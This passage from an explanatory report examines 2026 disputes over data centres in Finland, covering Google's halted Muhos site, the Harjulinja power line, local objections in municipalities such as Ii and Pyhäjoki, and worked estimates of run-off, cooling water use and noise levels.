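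STT's story of 6 November wrongly reported that in April Tuike Finland had asked the agency for an exemption, so that the authorities could decide on permits for the felling without waiting for the assessment. STT's correction, published on 25 November as Kaleva's *Oikaisu* (2026), explained that the company had asked for a case-specific decision, not an exemption. The mistake made the request look more damaging, because a company normally asks for an exemption when it knows that a rule forbids what it wants to do. It might well ask for a case-specific decision because it is unsure how the law applies.

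The correction came a day after The Break—Down published Bister's interview, and it weakens the case he made there, but it doesn't fully support Google either. The company would have had little reason to ask for a decision if it had been certain that forest use notifications were enough, so by April it seems at least to have known that the timing was open to question. If the agency clearly told Google to wait, Järvinen's defence would be hard to believe, but a vague answer, or none before the work began, would make an honest mistake more plausible.

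What Google knew could also affect the criminal case, because the offence requires intent or gross negligence. An honest and reasonable misreading of the law would count in the company's favour. It would be a better defence for the felling, where the law is open to some argument, than for digging ditches before giving notice of them.

### What has happened at the sites since

Stopping all work at Muhos would have left bare ground and open ditches exposed to the autumn rain. The agency therefore asked Tuike Finland which maintenance, safety and environmental measures the sites needed during the halt. It also gave the company until 5 November to submit a detailed plan for managing the water at Muhos, including during heavy rain and snowmelt, and said it could threaten a fine if the company failed to submit the plan.

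The company had already proposed spreading lime on the soil and building small limestone dams to filter the run-off. The agency considered these measures insufficient on their own to prevent acidic water containing metals from forming, and the company's monitoring had already detected signs of acidification. On the day of the deadline, Rahko (2026) reported in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen* that Tuike Finland had received more time.

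On 24 November the agency accepted that the new plan was specific enough and allowed Google to go ahead with the necessary water-management work at Muhos. Tuike Finland may build the embankments it proposed only as far as they are essential, and a certified sampler must take the water samples. The agency also recommended that the company use readings from automatic measuring stations in its reports. All other construction has to wait for the assessment.

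These measures are meant to prevent further damage. The agency's published demands do not include replanting, and Google did not offer to restore the forest when it apologised. That makes some sense while the company still hopes to build there. If it abandoned either site or failed to get its permits, the authorities would have to decide what should happen to the cleared land.

The halt will probably last into spring 2027. Kallio (2026), in *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli*, estimated in mid-October that completing the assessment could easily take half a year. Even if Tuike Finland finishes both reports by the end of December, as the agency expected, public comment and the agency's conclusion must still follow. At Muhos the company will also need the Water Act permit.

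## Which other projects met local opposition?

People in several parts of Finland were objecting to data centres before the news from Muhos broke. In July, residents of Ii, north of Oulu, spoke out against a Meta project. At the end of August, activists in the south-east called protests against data centres and against Harjulinja, a power line that would cross almost half the country. In late September, the municipal board of Pyhäjoki, on the coast south-west of Oulu, refused to start zoning for a data centre, three weeks after agreeing to do so for another.

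The marches of 7 November are hard to tie to any of these disputes. The demands listed in Tiedonantaja concern the whole industry, and the Helsinki march passed Google's office. Kontro describes a general call in Oulu for a pause and stricter rules. Some marchers in Tampere, Turku or Jyväskylä may have had a nearby site in mind, but the location of a march is not evidence of that.

There is also no sign so far of a dispute at Vaala, Google's third new northern site. *Google varautuu laajentamaan Vaalan datakeskuksen nelinkertaiseksi nopeasti* (Salmela and Kallio, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was preparing to expand the centre quickly to four times its initial size. At that point, Tuike Finland had only just submitted the scoping document for its environmental assessment.

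### The Harjulinja power line

Harjulinja is a power line that Fingrid would build from Koria, in the south-eastern city of Kouvola, to Pyhäjärvi, in the south of the region around Oulu. Liesmäki (2026), in *Datakeskuksia vastaan osoitetaan mieltä Harjulinjan reitillä*, gives its length as 550 kilometres. Fingrid's plans give a slightly lower total, with 181 to 196 kilometres in the northern part and 320 to 330 in the southern part. Fingrid's scoping document, *Harjulinja 2 x 400+110 kilovoltin voimajohtohanke*, covers only the northern part, from Pyhäjärvi to Kangasniemi.

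Data centres in the south would use some of the line's power, as would factories and households. The responsible minister said in a reply to members of parliament, published by the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta), that the grid needs strengthening mainly between north and south. Electricity generation is falling in the south and growing in the west and north, while industry is replacing fossil fuels with electricity.

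The line's opponents, who campaign as Ei Harjulinjaa ("No to Harjulinja"), treat the line and the data centres as one problem. They say that the centres, the quarries that supply their stone and the giant power lines destroy nature and raise the price of electricity. Large new customers in the south do add to the need for transmission. But the first data centre buildings in Kouvola were nearly finished in the spring of 2026, and Fingrid doesn't expect to build the northern part of the line until 2030–2032, so those buildings don't depend on it, although later expansion might.

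Landowners have more direct reasons to object. In *Kirjallinen kysymys kantaverkkoyhtiö Fingridin toiminnasta*, the Centre Party member of parliament Vesa Kallio and colleagues (2026) wrote that the line's corridor would be about 100 metres wide and would cross completely untouched country for hundreds of kilometres. They called the line one of the projects causing the most forest loss in Finland.

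The claim about forest loss is plausible. Where there is no existing line to follow, Fingrid plans a corridor 62 or 96 metres wide, including a ten-metre strip along each edge. About three-quarters of the route options in the north and just over half in the south would need a new corridor. If the final route has the same proportions, it would need about 320 kilometres of new corridor, covering 2,000 to 3,100 hectares. That is roughly four to six times the forest area Google cleared at Muhos and Otanmäki, though part of the corridor would cross fields, bogs and water. "Completely untouched" is an exaggeration, because most Finnish forest is managed for timber.

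Fingrid doesn't need every owner's consent. If the government grants a permit, Fingrid can take a permanent right to use the corridor in return for compensation. According to Maanmittauslaitos, the national land survey, owners along another Fingrid line, which crosses Vaala, Kajaani and other municipalities, keep their land but face limits on what they can build there and how tall their trees can grow. The limit on tree height is a problem for owners who live from forestry.

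The minister replied that the authorities protect landowners' rights at every stage, and that owners can comment twice during the environmental assessment. Their comments may influence the route. Fingrid told owners about new route options in *Harjulinjan voimajohtohankkeen ympäristövaikutusten arviointi etenee selostusvaiheeseen* (2025). Stopping the line would be much harder than influencing its route, because an owner who refuses to agree can still lose the right to decide how to use the land.

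### Kouvola and Mikkeli

Liesmäki lists protests planned for Saturday 29 August, Finnish Nature Day, at three places in Kouvola and at a data centre building site in Mikkeli. Protests in Lahti and Lappeenranta were to follow on Monday 31 August. Lahti and Lappeenranta are well away from the planned Harjulinja line, so the series was at least as much about data centres as about the line.

Pekka Väisänen, who chairs the regional association Järvi-Suomen puolesta ("For the Finnish Lakeland"), said beforehand that the protesters were the first to dissent in a completely unanimous society. Society was no longer unanimous within three weeks, when the citizens' initiative passed 50,000 signatures.

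atNorth, a Nordic company that rents data centre capacity to other businesses, has sites at two of the places in Kouvola, Koria and Ummeljoki. Its whole Kouvola campus would have a capacity of 430 MW, according to New Project Media's *atNorth secures vital power corridor for 430 MW Kouvola data centre project*. That is more than the combined capacity of Finland's 50 working data centres in November.

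On 6 July the national land survey gave atNorth an advance possession permit for two new power lines, which allows the company to take over the land it needs for them before the full procedure is finished. Landowners in Kouvola can therefore be forced to hand over land for one company's campus, as others may be for the national grid. This supports the activists' view that data centres and power lines are part of the same issue.

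atNorth's public case for the campus is about work. atNorth's *Kouvola's data center cluster begins to take shape* (2026) gives figures of about 60 jobs in the first phase and about 200 over time. At full size that would be roughly one job for every two megawatts. The jobs may matter a great deal in Kouvola, but they don't answer an objection about forests or electricity prices. The protests also came late. The first buildings at both sites had been approaching completion since March.

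The British company Compute Nordic plans two data centres in Mikkeli for training and running AI models, and will accept only customers from NATO countries, according to Ground News' *A Data Center Is Coming to Mikkeli* (2026), which summarises a Yle report. The Mikkeli protest may have taken place at one of the two sites.

### Ii: a quiet road and five data centres

The best-documented complaints from people living near a planned data centre come from Ii, where Valoa Networks, a Meta subsidiary, wants to build in the countryside at Herva. Residents of the nearby village of Yli-Olhava fear that the data centre will spoil the peace of the area and reduce the value of their homes, according to *Iin datakeskushanke herättää pelkoa hankealueella* (Kari, 2026).

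Auvo and Tarja Anisimaa live about six kilometres from the site, on a gravel road that leads to it. Auvo Anisimaa's biggest worry was what he called the insane growth in traffic. The road carries about 30 vehicles a day and could carry 1,700, including heavy lorries and vehicles taking people to work, an average of one every 50 seconds, day and night.

The official response to the traffic is to improve the roads, and plans include widening the Olhava road and replacing four bridges (Virtanen, 2026, *Datakeskuksen ansiosta Iin liian kapeille kinttupoluille suunnitellaan parannuksia*). The headline presents this as a benefit of the data centre for Ii. It is one for people who have put up with narrow roads, but it doesn't help households that chose the area for its light traffic.

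Residents also criticised the municipality for telling them too little about the project. The municipal manager defended the way Ii had informed people.

Two months later Ii began zoning several hundred hectares around the Isokangas substation for four more large data centres. The public already knew about one of them, a centre of up to 500 MW that Ingrid Capacity wants to build in stages. The other three became public on 24 September, the day the zoning started, according to *Iihin suunnitellaan jo viittä suurta datakeskusta* (Kallio, 2026). Residents could still comment on the plans, but the municipality had already decided to prepare for all four.

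Helena Illikainen, who heads economic development in Ii, said that planning the centres together would make it easier to protect nature, and that the centres would let the municipality benefit more from the electricity produced there. Her first argument has some merit, because one plan for the whole area can keep a continuous stretch of forest or combine access roads, which is harder if each company plans its own plot.

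By mid-October the municipality sounded more cautious. The municipal manager, Marjukka Manninen, called the market overheated and said this was leading to "queue-jumping" (Koskela 2026, *Iissä tiedetään datakeskusten riskit*). Manninen was glad that other projects in the region were further ahead, because Ii could learn from them. The interview appeared nine days after the state authority had told Google to stop work at Muhos, so Manninen was probably thinking of that project. Ii is also putting more resources into planning. But it is zoning five data centres in parallel, which makes it harder to learn from the other projects. If a problem appears at Muhos in 2027, all five plans in Ii may already be well advanced.

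### Pyhäjoki: three proposals and one refusal

By September 2026, three companies had proposed data centres in Pyhäjoki, which has about 3,000 inhabitants. Hyperco Intelligence's proposal was the first and most advanced. According to *Pyhäjoen datakeskus, YVA-selostus* (2026), a comment by the natural resources institute Luke, the planning area covers about 345 hectares, and the company assessed two alternatives that differ in how much of the land the centre would occupy.

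Consultants surveyed residents for the assessment and reported the results in January. The project's boundaries changed afterwards, but Vuorela, Tolonen and Leppänen (2026) wrote in *Pyhäjoen datakeskus asukaskyselyraportti* that they did not expect this to affect the results. They may be right, but people who live close to a boundary tend to care where it runs, and only a new survey could have shown whether the results still held.

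On 17 June, the Licensing and Supervision Agency (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto) issued its conclusion on the environmental effects of Hyperco's project, *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelyn perusteltu päätelmä* (2026). This completed Hyperco's environmental impact assessment, a procedure Google was still going through when it felled the forest at Muhos.

The second company was Verda Cloud, a Finnish AI firm that wants to build a data centre in the Hanhela area. The municipal board agreed in early September to start zoning for it, according to Myllykoski (2026) in *Suomalainen tekoälyfirma suunnittelee datakeskusta Pyhäjoelle, kunnanhallitus päätti kaavoituksen aloittamisesta*.

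The third, Enetron Park, asked the municipality to draw up a master plan for the area and a detailed plan for the site of its data centre. On 28 September the board rejected the request 5–2. Eija Flink of the Left Alliance proposed the rejection, and Kaisa Salmivuori-Väänänen of the National Coalition, the prime minister's party, seconded it, as Myllykoski (2026) reports in *Pyhäjoki torppasi Enetron Parkin datakeskuksen*.

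The municipal manager, Matti Soronen, said the matter would probably end there. Enetron Park was surprised and disappointed. Its representative, Jarmo Keto, said the company would study the decision and talk to the municipality, but that the centre now looked very unlikely to come to Pyhäjoki.

The case ended before residents had a draft plan to comment on or a decision to challenge in court. In Finland a company can propose a zoning plan, but the municipality chooses whether to make one. A refusal at this stage does little harm to anyone. Enetron Park lost its preparatory work and some time, and nobody had felled any trees.

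It is unclear why the board rejected the proposal. The board can't have been opposed to data centres in general, since it had just started zoning for Verda Cloud. Its members may have disliked the location, doubted the company, or thought that two data centres were enough for a small municipality. The news about Muhos had broken less than two weeks earlier and could have made them more careful. The two members who led the rejection came from opposite sides of national politics, so the opposition was not purely left-wing.

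### Secrecy in Seinäjoki, Tervola and Jokela

The complaint in Ii about poor information also arose in Seinäjoki, where Pure Data Centres Group plans a campus that could exceed 550 MW. *Salamyhkäisyys datakeskusten ympärillä herättää vastustusta ja sopii huonosti Suomeen* (2026), a July editorial in the regional newspaper Ilkka-Pohjalainen, argued that secrecy around data centres was feeding opposition and suited Finland poorly. People feared electricity shortages and rising prices, and the newspaper called on both the builders and the municipalities selling them land to answer questions. An editorial is weaker evidence of local opposition than the named residents in Ii, but this newspaper has readers on both sides.

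The Seinäjoki project also shows how one building site can lead to disputes elsewhere, because the data centre needs new power lines. The grid there has no capacity left, so the regional grid company EPV Alueverkko plans a 12-kilometre line for the data centre, crossing the lake Kyrkösjärvi (Latvala 2026, *Sähkönsiirtokapasiteetti on loppu*). The line would cost €4–8 million, at most about half a percent of the price of the campus, so cost is unlikely to stop it. A month later, the next four halls had their building permits and the expanding centre needed two new lines (Latvala 2026, *Seinäjoen laajeneva datakeskus tarvitsee kaksi uutta voimajohtoa*).

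In Tervola, Lapland, the argument was about what a zoning decision commits a municipality to. On 29 September, the regional newspaper Lapin Kansa published *Avoin kirje Tervolan päättäjille* (2026), an open letter to local decision-makers about openness and data centres. Six days later it printed another letter, *Kaavoituspäätös ei tarkoita datakeskuksen hyväksymistä* (2026), whose title means "A zoning decision does not mean approving the data centre".

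That is legally correct, because the company still needs an environmental assessment and permits. But those later decisions depend mainly on whether the project meets legal requirements, so residents who wait for a more final vote may not get one.

The comparable project nearest to Helsinki is at Jokela, in the municipality of Tuusula. It would need a new 110-kilovolt power line to a substation in neighbouring Nurmijärvi. The municipality's *Resident survey on the impact of the planned data centre in Jokela* (2026) names the developer as Jokelan Vihreä Maa Oy, roughly "Jokela Green Land Ltd". The survey report from May, *Asukaskyselyn tulokset* (Soininen, Piltonen and Halonen, 2026), calls the project QTS Jokela, after an American data centre operator.

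The survey was part of the environmental assessment and is not itself a sign of opposition. Google is working in the north as Tuike Finland, and Meta as Valoa Networks. Using a separate company for each project is normal business practice, but a resident who sees only that company's name on a public notice cannot easily tell who will use the data centre or how large it might become.

### What the municipalities decided

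Five of seven municipal decisions taken between June and October 2026 let the projects go ahead. Kontro (2026) reports in *Sieviin kaavaillaan uutta datakeskusta* that in June the board in Sievi, south of Oulu, allowed a zoning proposal for a large industrial area to proceed, and that the municipal manager called Sievi the best place in Finland to build. Simo, on the coast north of Ii, started zoning in September for the developer Helios Nordic Energy, according to *Simoon suunnitteilla uusi datakeskus* (Marttala, 2026).

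Laihia (Laihela in Swedish), near Vaasa, was more hesitant. In October its board sent a proposal to lease out a data centre plot back for further preparation, according to Leiviskä (2026), in *Laihian päättäjät palauttivat datakeskustontin vuokraamisen uudelleenvalmisteluun*. The board can still approve the lease later. A shortage of grid capacity was already threatening to delay a data centre there, so the board may lose very little by waiting.

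| Municipality | Project | Decision in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sievi | Industrial area at Kukonkylä | Zoning proposal may proceed, June | Kontro |
| Pyhäjoki | Verda Cloud | Zoning started, early September | Myllykoski |
| Seinäjoki | Four more halls | Building permits granted, by 23 September | Latvala |
| Ii | Four centres at Isokangas | Zoning started, September | Kallio |
| Pyhäjoki | Enetron Park | Zoning refused 5–2, 28 September | Myllykoski |
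| Simo | Helios Nordic Energy | Zoning started, late September | Marttala |
| Laihia | Lease of a plot | Sent back for more preparation, October | Leiviskä |

These seven decisions suggest that the Muhos case did not turn local politicians against data centres in general, though the sample is not representative. Ii and Simo both started zoning after the news broke. Pyhäjoki's refusal and Laihia's pause also came afterwards, but both municipalities had enough other reasons to hesitate.

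The recurring complaints in Ii, Seinäjoki and Tervola, and along Harjulinja, were more often about poor information, electricity, and damage to land and surroundings than about the extreme water use and noise described in American stories. Sakari Bister of Rein in the Data Centres told The Break—Down that Finns had been following those stories. Municipalities can do a good deal about poor information by publishing plans earlier and naming the companies behind them, but they have almost no influence over the price of electricity.

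### Did municipalities approve projects because they need the money?

Bister's explanation is that data centres look like a last hope to municipalities short of money. This is plausible for small places with few other investors. Local officials also give other reasons. Illikainen, for example, hopes that Ii will gain more from its own electricity production.

Pyhäjoki's finances can't have changed much between its two votes in September, so if the board had simply wanted as much tax revenue as possible, it would have started zoning for Enetron Park too. The need for revenue may explain why a municipality welcomes its first data centre, but it explains less well which later projects the municipality accepts. The two projects already under way may have made it easier for Pyhäjoki to turn down a third.

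Voters seem to think about data centres in a similar way. In a poll for the Helsinki energy company Helen, 49% of Finns said they would accept a data centre in their area if it brought the region economic benefits, and 75% said they accept data centres if the waste heat goes into district heating, according to Helen's *Finns accept data centres when they deliver tangible benefits* (2026). Only the first figure is about people's own area, and Helen has an interest in the second because it sells district heating. Waste heat is also hard to offer at a place like Herva, which has few homes nearby to warm.

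## How well founded are the complaints about water and noise?

The best-founded complaint is about muddy water from Google's building site at Muhos, where workers had also reported problems. The fear that data centres will use up local water comes mainly from drier countries and applies to few places in Finland. Noise is harder to judge because it depends on how close people live and on equipment that is not yet running at most of the disputed sites.

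### Who complained about what

Reports of the marches on 7 November sometimes mixed up the concerns of protesters in different countries. Czinkóczi (2026), writing for a Hungarian news site, covered the Irish and Finnish protests together, with a one-line summary about fears of water pollution and noise. In the article itself, the marchers in Dublin raise those fears. The Finnish concern, from a statement by Luontoliitto, is that companies are announcing data centres faster and faster while regulation fails to keep up.

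Finnish accounts agree with this. The main demands in Tiedonantaja concern permits, the number of data centres, electricity and sanctions for environmental destruction. The sanctions could cover a polluted stream, so the marchers had some concern for water, but they did not put it first. Sakari Bister mentions water use and noise in The Break—Down, but is referring to American news stories, not Finnish sites.

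People in Muhos had their own complaint about water. Helaakoski (2026), in *Googlen datakeskustyömaa Muhoksella on pysäytetty, mutta savivesi valuu yhä oululaisten käyttöveteen*, describes how the local activist Antti Jakonen filled a bottle from a ditch. Jakonen had been documenting discharges from the site for weeks. The water was brown and cloudy. Humus from forest soil makes ditch water brown, but the water should not have been cloudy.

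The noise complaints are mostly about data centres that don't exist yet. In Ii, for example, residents near Meta's planned centre fear it will disturb the peace of the area, and their most specific worry is traffic.

### Muddy water from the building site

Forest trees catch some of the rain and draw water out of the ground, while roots and moss hold the soil in place. After felling, more rain reaches the ground and less of it evaporates. Once a builder also strips the topsoil, rain washes fine particles out of the bare ground. New ditches then carry the water away quickly, and the flow often erodes their banks.

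Each millimetre of rain on the 330 hectares that Google cleared at Muhos amounts to 3,300 cubic metres of water. A very wet day with 30 millimetres of rain brings about 100,000 cubic metres, and much of that has to drain away within a day or two.

The solids in the run-off make streams cloudy and settle on the gravel where salmon and trout lay their eggs, cutting off the eggs' oxygen. Phosphorus travels with the soil particles and nitrogen leaches from decaying branches and stumps, and both feed algae. Dissolved organic matter darkens the water, and the bacteria that break it down use up oxygen.

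Builders usually run such water through a pond so that the solids can sink. This works well for sand but badly for clay. A grain of fine sand a tenth of a millimetre across sinks a metre in two or three minutes, but a clay particle two thousandths of a millimetre across takes several days. In heavy rain the water leaves the pond long before the clay has settled. Clay would explain why Jakonen's bottle was cloudy.

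Björn Klöve, professor of water engineering at the University of Oulu, said in *Datakeskuksen työmaa samensi Muhoksen vedet* (Aitoaho, 2026) that the effects of the earthworks depend on the soil they expose, how the builder drains the water and what sort of water body receives it. He does not think the mud itself is the decisive issue. A project as large as Muhos needs special care, and Klöve said the risks can be identified before the earthworks begin. Identifying them is one purpose of an environmental impact assessment.

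The soil may be the most serious problem at Muhos. Much of the land near Finland's west coast was once seabed, and some of it contains iron sulphides, which do little harm while the ground is waterlogged. When ditches lower the water table, air reaches the sulphides and they turn into sulphuric acid, which dissolves aluminium and other metals in the soil. Rain then washes the acid and metals into streams, where they can kill fish.

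The Licensing and Supervision Agency's concern about acidic water containing metals fits this process, as do the signs of acidification in Tuike Finland's own monitoring. Lime neutralises acid that has already formed but doesn't stop more from forming, which may be why the agency considered lime and limestone dams insufficient on their own. Drained sulphide soil can go on producing acid for decades, whereas mud becomes less of a problem once plants cover the ground again.

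### Did it reach Oulu's drinking water?

Helaakoski's article appeared under a heading about water running from Google's site into the drinking glasses of people in Oulu. The site does drain into the Oulujoki, and Oulu takes its tap water from the river downstream, but the river greatly dilutes the run-off.

The Oulujoki carries about 250 cubic metres a second on average, or nearly 22 million cubic metres a day. If all 100,000 cubic metres from the very wet day reached it within 24 hours, they would be less than half a percent of the flow. If the run-off contained 500 milligrams of solids per litre, which would make it very muddy, it would add about 2 milligrams per litre to the river. Oulu's waterworks already have to remove humus and fine particles from the river water.

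The site very probably added some clay to the water that Oulu treats, but this is not evidence that the tap water got worse. The ditches and small streams between the site and the river are in much more danger, because the run-off reaches them almost undiluted.

It is well established that muddy water left the site. The agency and the municipality both heard of the trouble in August, and Demokraatti's *STT* (2026) includes a September photograph of muddy water at the edge of the site. According to a caption in Demokraatti, autumn rain had added to the muddy water by late November. Stanciuc reports that the agency also found the company's first water plans too weak to show that it could control the effects. The drainage questions that police are investigating belong to this part of the dispute and are unrelated to cooling, because there is no data centre at Muhos.

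How much damage the water did is still unknown. Demokraatti's report on the agency's November decision gives no concentrations of solids or metals. The agency requires a certified sampler to take the samples, which should make future figures more reliable. They will still be hard to interpret without samples from before the felling or from a similar stream nearby, because ordinary forestry drainage and peat extraction also put solids and humus into northern rivers, and Google is responsible only for what it added.

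### How much water cooling uses

How much water a data centre needs to remove heat depends on its cooling system. The three main systems differ so much that a figure from one data centre may not apply to another.

| Cooling system | Where the heat goes | Water used up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | Into the air, with water vapour | About 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat | High demand on warm days, and salty waste water |
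| Closed loop with dry coolers | Into the air, driven by fans | Almost none after filling | Fan noise, and more electricity in warm weather |
| Seawater or river water | Into the sea or river | Very little, though a large flow passes through | Warm discharge |

An evaporative cooling system lets some of its water evaporate, and the vapour carries the heat away. A 100 MW data centre that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3,500 cubic metres of water a day, about as much as 29,000 Finns use at home, at 120 litres each. The operator would need some more water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

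The American stories about water use come from evaporative cooling in hot, dry regions, where a data centre may need it for much of the year and may compete with homes and farms for water. In Finland the outside air is cold enough to cool a data centre without evaporation for most of the year. A 100 MW centre that used full evaporation only on the 30 warmest days would use about 105,000 cubic metres of water a year, compared with 1.3 million if it did so all year.

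Finland also has far more water to spare. Even the full 3,500 cubic metres a day is less than 0.02% of the Oulujoki's average flow. So the fear that data centres will use up the water is not well founded for the country as a whole.

The complaint about water could still be right in a particular municipality. Pyhäjoki has about 3,000 inhabitants, and a waterworks serving that many people could not easily supply a centre that needed as much drinking water on a hot day as 29,000 people. A yearly average would hide the problem, because the demand would come in a few weeks of summer, when households also use more water. Anyone assessing a project therefore needs to know its maximum daily water use and whether that water comes from the municipal network.

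A closed loop avoids most of this. The same water, often mixed with antifreeze, circulates between the computers and a set of outdoor radiators called dry coolers, where fans blow air past the pipes. The loop needs topping up only for leaks and maintenance. It works less well in hot weather, when the fans have to run fast and the operator may also need refrigeration machines. An operator who uses a closed loop to address complaints about water may therefore use more electricity and make more noise.

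### Warm and treated water

Google's existing centre at Hamina cools its computers with seawater, which it draws from the Gulf of Finland through a tunnel that once served a paper mill. The seawater passes through heat exchangers and never touches the computers. The centre then mixes it with fresh seawater to cool it and returns nearly all of it to the gulf.

The discharge can still affect the sea by warming it. Warmer water holds less oxygen, lets algae grow for longer and weakens the winter ice. A cooling system that warms the water by five degrees needs a flow of nearly 4 cubic metres a second to remove 80 MW of heat, which is the amount of power Hamina drew in 2025.

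The heat from Hamina's cooling may matter near the outlet, but it is small for the gulf as a whole. The Loviisa nuclear plant, whose power Google has agreed to buy, releases roughly 2,000 MW of heat into the same sea, about 25 times as much. The added demand for nuclear power may therefore warm the sea more than Hamina's cooling does, although Loviisa would release that heat whoever bought the electricity.

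If a data centre put 100 MW of heat into a small lake of one square kilometre, the surface would have to give off an extra 100 watts per square metre, and the lake would probably become a few degrees warmer. That would be a serious change for cold-water fish. The complaint about warm discharge is therefore plausible for inland sites that cool with lake water, but weak for those that cool with air.

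Some cooling systems also produce waste water containing chemicals. Operators add chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, and evaporation concentrates these along with the water's natural salts. Antifreeze can leak from a closed loop. The volumes are much smaller than in seawater cooling, so an operator can usually send the water to a treatment plant. The permit should specify where the water goes and what it may contain.

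### Where the noise comes from

Most of the noise from data centres comes from their cooling fans, which run day and night. Much of the sound is a rush of air with no distinct pitch, but a fan also produces a tone as its blades pass a fixed part of its housing. A fan with six blades that turns ten times a second hums at 60 hertz, a deep bass note. Motors and power electronics can add higher notes.

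Cedar News' *Datakeskusten sirisevä melu voi tunkeutua koteihin* (2026), a summary of a Yle story published a week after the marches, quotes in its headline a researcher's warning that noise from data centres can get into homes and that the ear does not get used to it. It describes the noise as *sirisevä*, a word Finns also use for the sound of grasshoppers.

Backup generators are louder but rarely run. Operators test them regularly, usually in the daytime for an hour or less, and otherwise use them only when the power fails.

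Decibels (dB) measure sound on a logarithmic scale, so two equal machines produce 3 dB more than one, and ten produce 10 dB more. People tend to hear a 10 dB increase as roughly a doubling of loudness. Most noise rules use a version of the scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, because the ear is less sensitive to it.

A 1992 Finnish government decision sets guideline values for outdoor noise, averaged over the whole day (7 am to 10 pm) or the whole night.

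| Area | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Existing residential areas | 55 dB | 50 dB |
| New residential areas | 55 dB | 45 dB |
| Holiday-home areas | 45 dB | 40 dB |

The guideline values for noise inside homes are 35 dB by day and 30 dB by night. If the noise contains a clear tone, the assessor adds 5 dB to the measurement before comparing it with the guideline. The guideline values do not bind a company directly, but authorities use them when setting permit conditions, which are binding.

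### How loud it would be at a house

A machine's sound power is how much noise it gives out, which differs from the sound level that reaches a listener. If a data centre has 100 outdoor coolers, each with a sound power of 90 dB, their combined sound power is 110 dB, because 100 equal machines add 20 dB to the sound power of one.

Over open ground the sound spreads out in a growing half-sphere. The level at a distance of *r* metres is then about

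110 − 20 × log₁₀(*r*) − 8

At 500 metres, this gives 110 − 54 − 8 = 48 dB. That is 2 dB below the night-time guideline for existing residential areas, but 3 dB above the one for new areas and 8 dB above the one for holiday homes. If the coolers hum at a clear pitch, the extra 5 dB brings the figure to 53 dB, which is above all three guidelines.

The same formula gives the distance at which the noise falls to each guideline level. If each cooler serves 1 MW, the 100 coolers would serve a 100 MW centre, and a campus like the one planned at Seinäjoki would need about 550.

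| Night-time guideline | Distance needed, 100 coolers | Distance needed, 550 coolers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dB, existing residential area | 400 m | 930 m |
| 45 dB, new residential area | 710 m | 1,660 m |
| 40 dB, holiday-home area | 1,260 m | 2,950 m |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts for any real site. A campus also spreads its coolers over a wide area, so they do not behave quite like a single source. Roughly, though, the table shows that noise from a large data centre can be a problem for people one or two kilometres away, but hardly for people much further off.

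Auvo and Tarja Anisimaa live six kilometres from Meta's planned site in Ii. By this formula, 100 coolers would produce about 26 dB at that distance, and the air would absorb some of that. Even several times as many coolers would stay below every outdoor guideline. The Anisimaas worry about the lorries on their road, and they have better reason to worry about those than about the coolers.

Real conditions can change the result by 10 dB or more. Soft ground absorbs sound, and a hill or wall that blocks the view of the fans may reduce the level by 5 to 15 dB. On a calm, clear night, warm air above the cold ground bends sound back down and can raise the level far away. Sound also carries well over a frozen lake. A belt of forest reduces noise a little, so neighbours lose a little protection when a site is cleared right up to its edge.

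Fan design matters at least as much. Slowing a fan by a fifth makes it about 5 dB quieter, and halving its speed makes it about 15 dB quieter. An operator can therefore make a site much quieter, with the same cooling, by buying more coolers and running their fans slowly. Cold weather also reduces the noise, because the fans don't need to run as hard. The loudest nights are likely to be in the hottest weeks of summer, when people sleep with their windows open.

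Low hums are the hardest to deal with. A 60-hertz sound wave is nearly six metres long, so it bends around a wall that would stop higher notes, and it passes more easily through house walls and windows. The weighted scale takes about 26 dB off a sound at 63 hertz, so a meter can show a modest value while people in a bedroom hear a constant drone. Finnish health rules for housing therefore set separate night-time limits for low frequencies, but an outdoor calculation like the one above cannot show whether a house will meet them.

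Averages can also hide short periods of loud noise. Suppose a centre has 40 generators, each with a sound power of 105 dB. Testing one at a time would produce 43 dB at 500 metres, while running all 40 in a power cut would produce 59 dB. An hour at 59 dB averages out to about 47 dB over the 15-hour day, which meets the daytime guideline. Most people would accept the noise in an emergency, but they might not if the operator tested all the generators together every month.

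### Should Finns expect the American noise disputes?

In early July, residents in Wisconsin sued Microsoft over the hum from a data centre. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports that they say the hum is a nuisance and hurts property values, and that it is hard to measure. People living near other American data centres have reported headaches, stress and poor sleep, according to *Datakeskuksen melu sai asukkaat tarttumaan oikeustoimiin Yhdysvalloissa* (Uusitalo and Kiuttu, 2026). These self-reports don't establish that the noise caused every symptom, but a constant sound at night can disturb sleep.

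Outi Ampuja, who has studied noise and silence at the University of Helsinki for more than 20 years, told Uusitalo and Kiuttu that she thought operators in the United States had done too little about noise and had built too close to homes, judging by the complaints there. She was not very worried about the same problems arising in Finland, where larger projects need an environmental impact assessment. The assessment checks whether the noise will exceed the guideline values, and if it will, the developer has to reduce it.

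The distances support this explanation. Some American data centres stand less than 100 metres from houses. At 100 metres, the 100 coolers in the example would produce 62 dB, 14 dB more than at 500 metres and far above any Finnish night-time value. Many of the largest Finnish projects are in forests or on old industrial land, and few of their neighbours would be that close.

The researcher in the Yle story, who has studied the environmental assessments of data-centre projects, said that a plant's real noise becomes clear only when it starts up, according to Cedar News. The industry replied that Finnish law protects people well.

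Ampuja and this researcher can both be right. A company is unlikely to get permission under the law for a large centre that is obviously too loud. But the developer pays for the noise assessment, which depends on a model. If the finished fans have a stronger tone than the model assumed, or run faster in a heatwave, a project that passed by 2 dB will fail. Authorities can guard against this by requiring measurements at the nearest homes after the centre opens, on a hot night with the cooling at full power, and by making the operator reduce any noise above the limit.

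Even a data centre that meets every noise guideline may be easy to hear. Background noise on a still night in the Finnish countryside can be below 30 dB, so a steady 40 dB hum would make the place noticeably louder for people who moved there for the quiet. Residents who complain about this are right about the noise, but they want more quiet than the guidelines require, and permit conditions are unlikely to be strict enough to provide it.

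The worst noise problems may come from smaller data centres. Ampuja said that these do not necessarily need an environmental permit or a full assessment, though the authorities can require them and the centres must still meet Finnish noise obligations. A 5 MW centre, the average size of those that rented out space in 2025, might have five of the coolers in the example. They would produce about 55 dB at a house 50 metres away, more than the 550 coolers of a large campus would at a house a kilometre away.

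## Would the data centres strain the grid and raise electricity bills?

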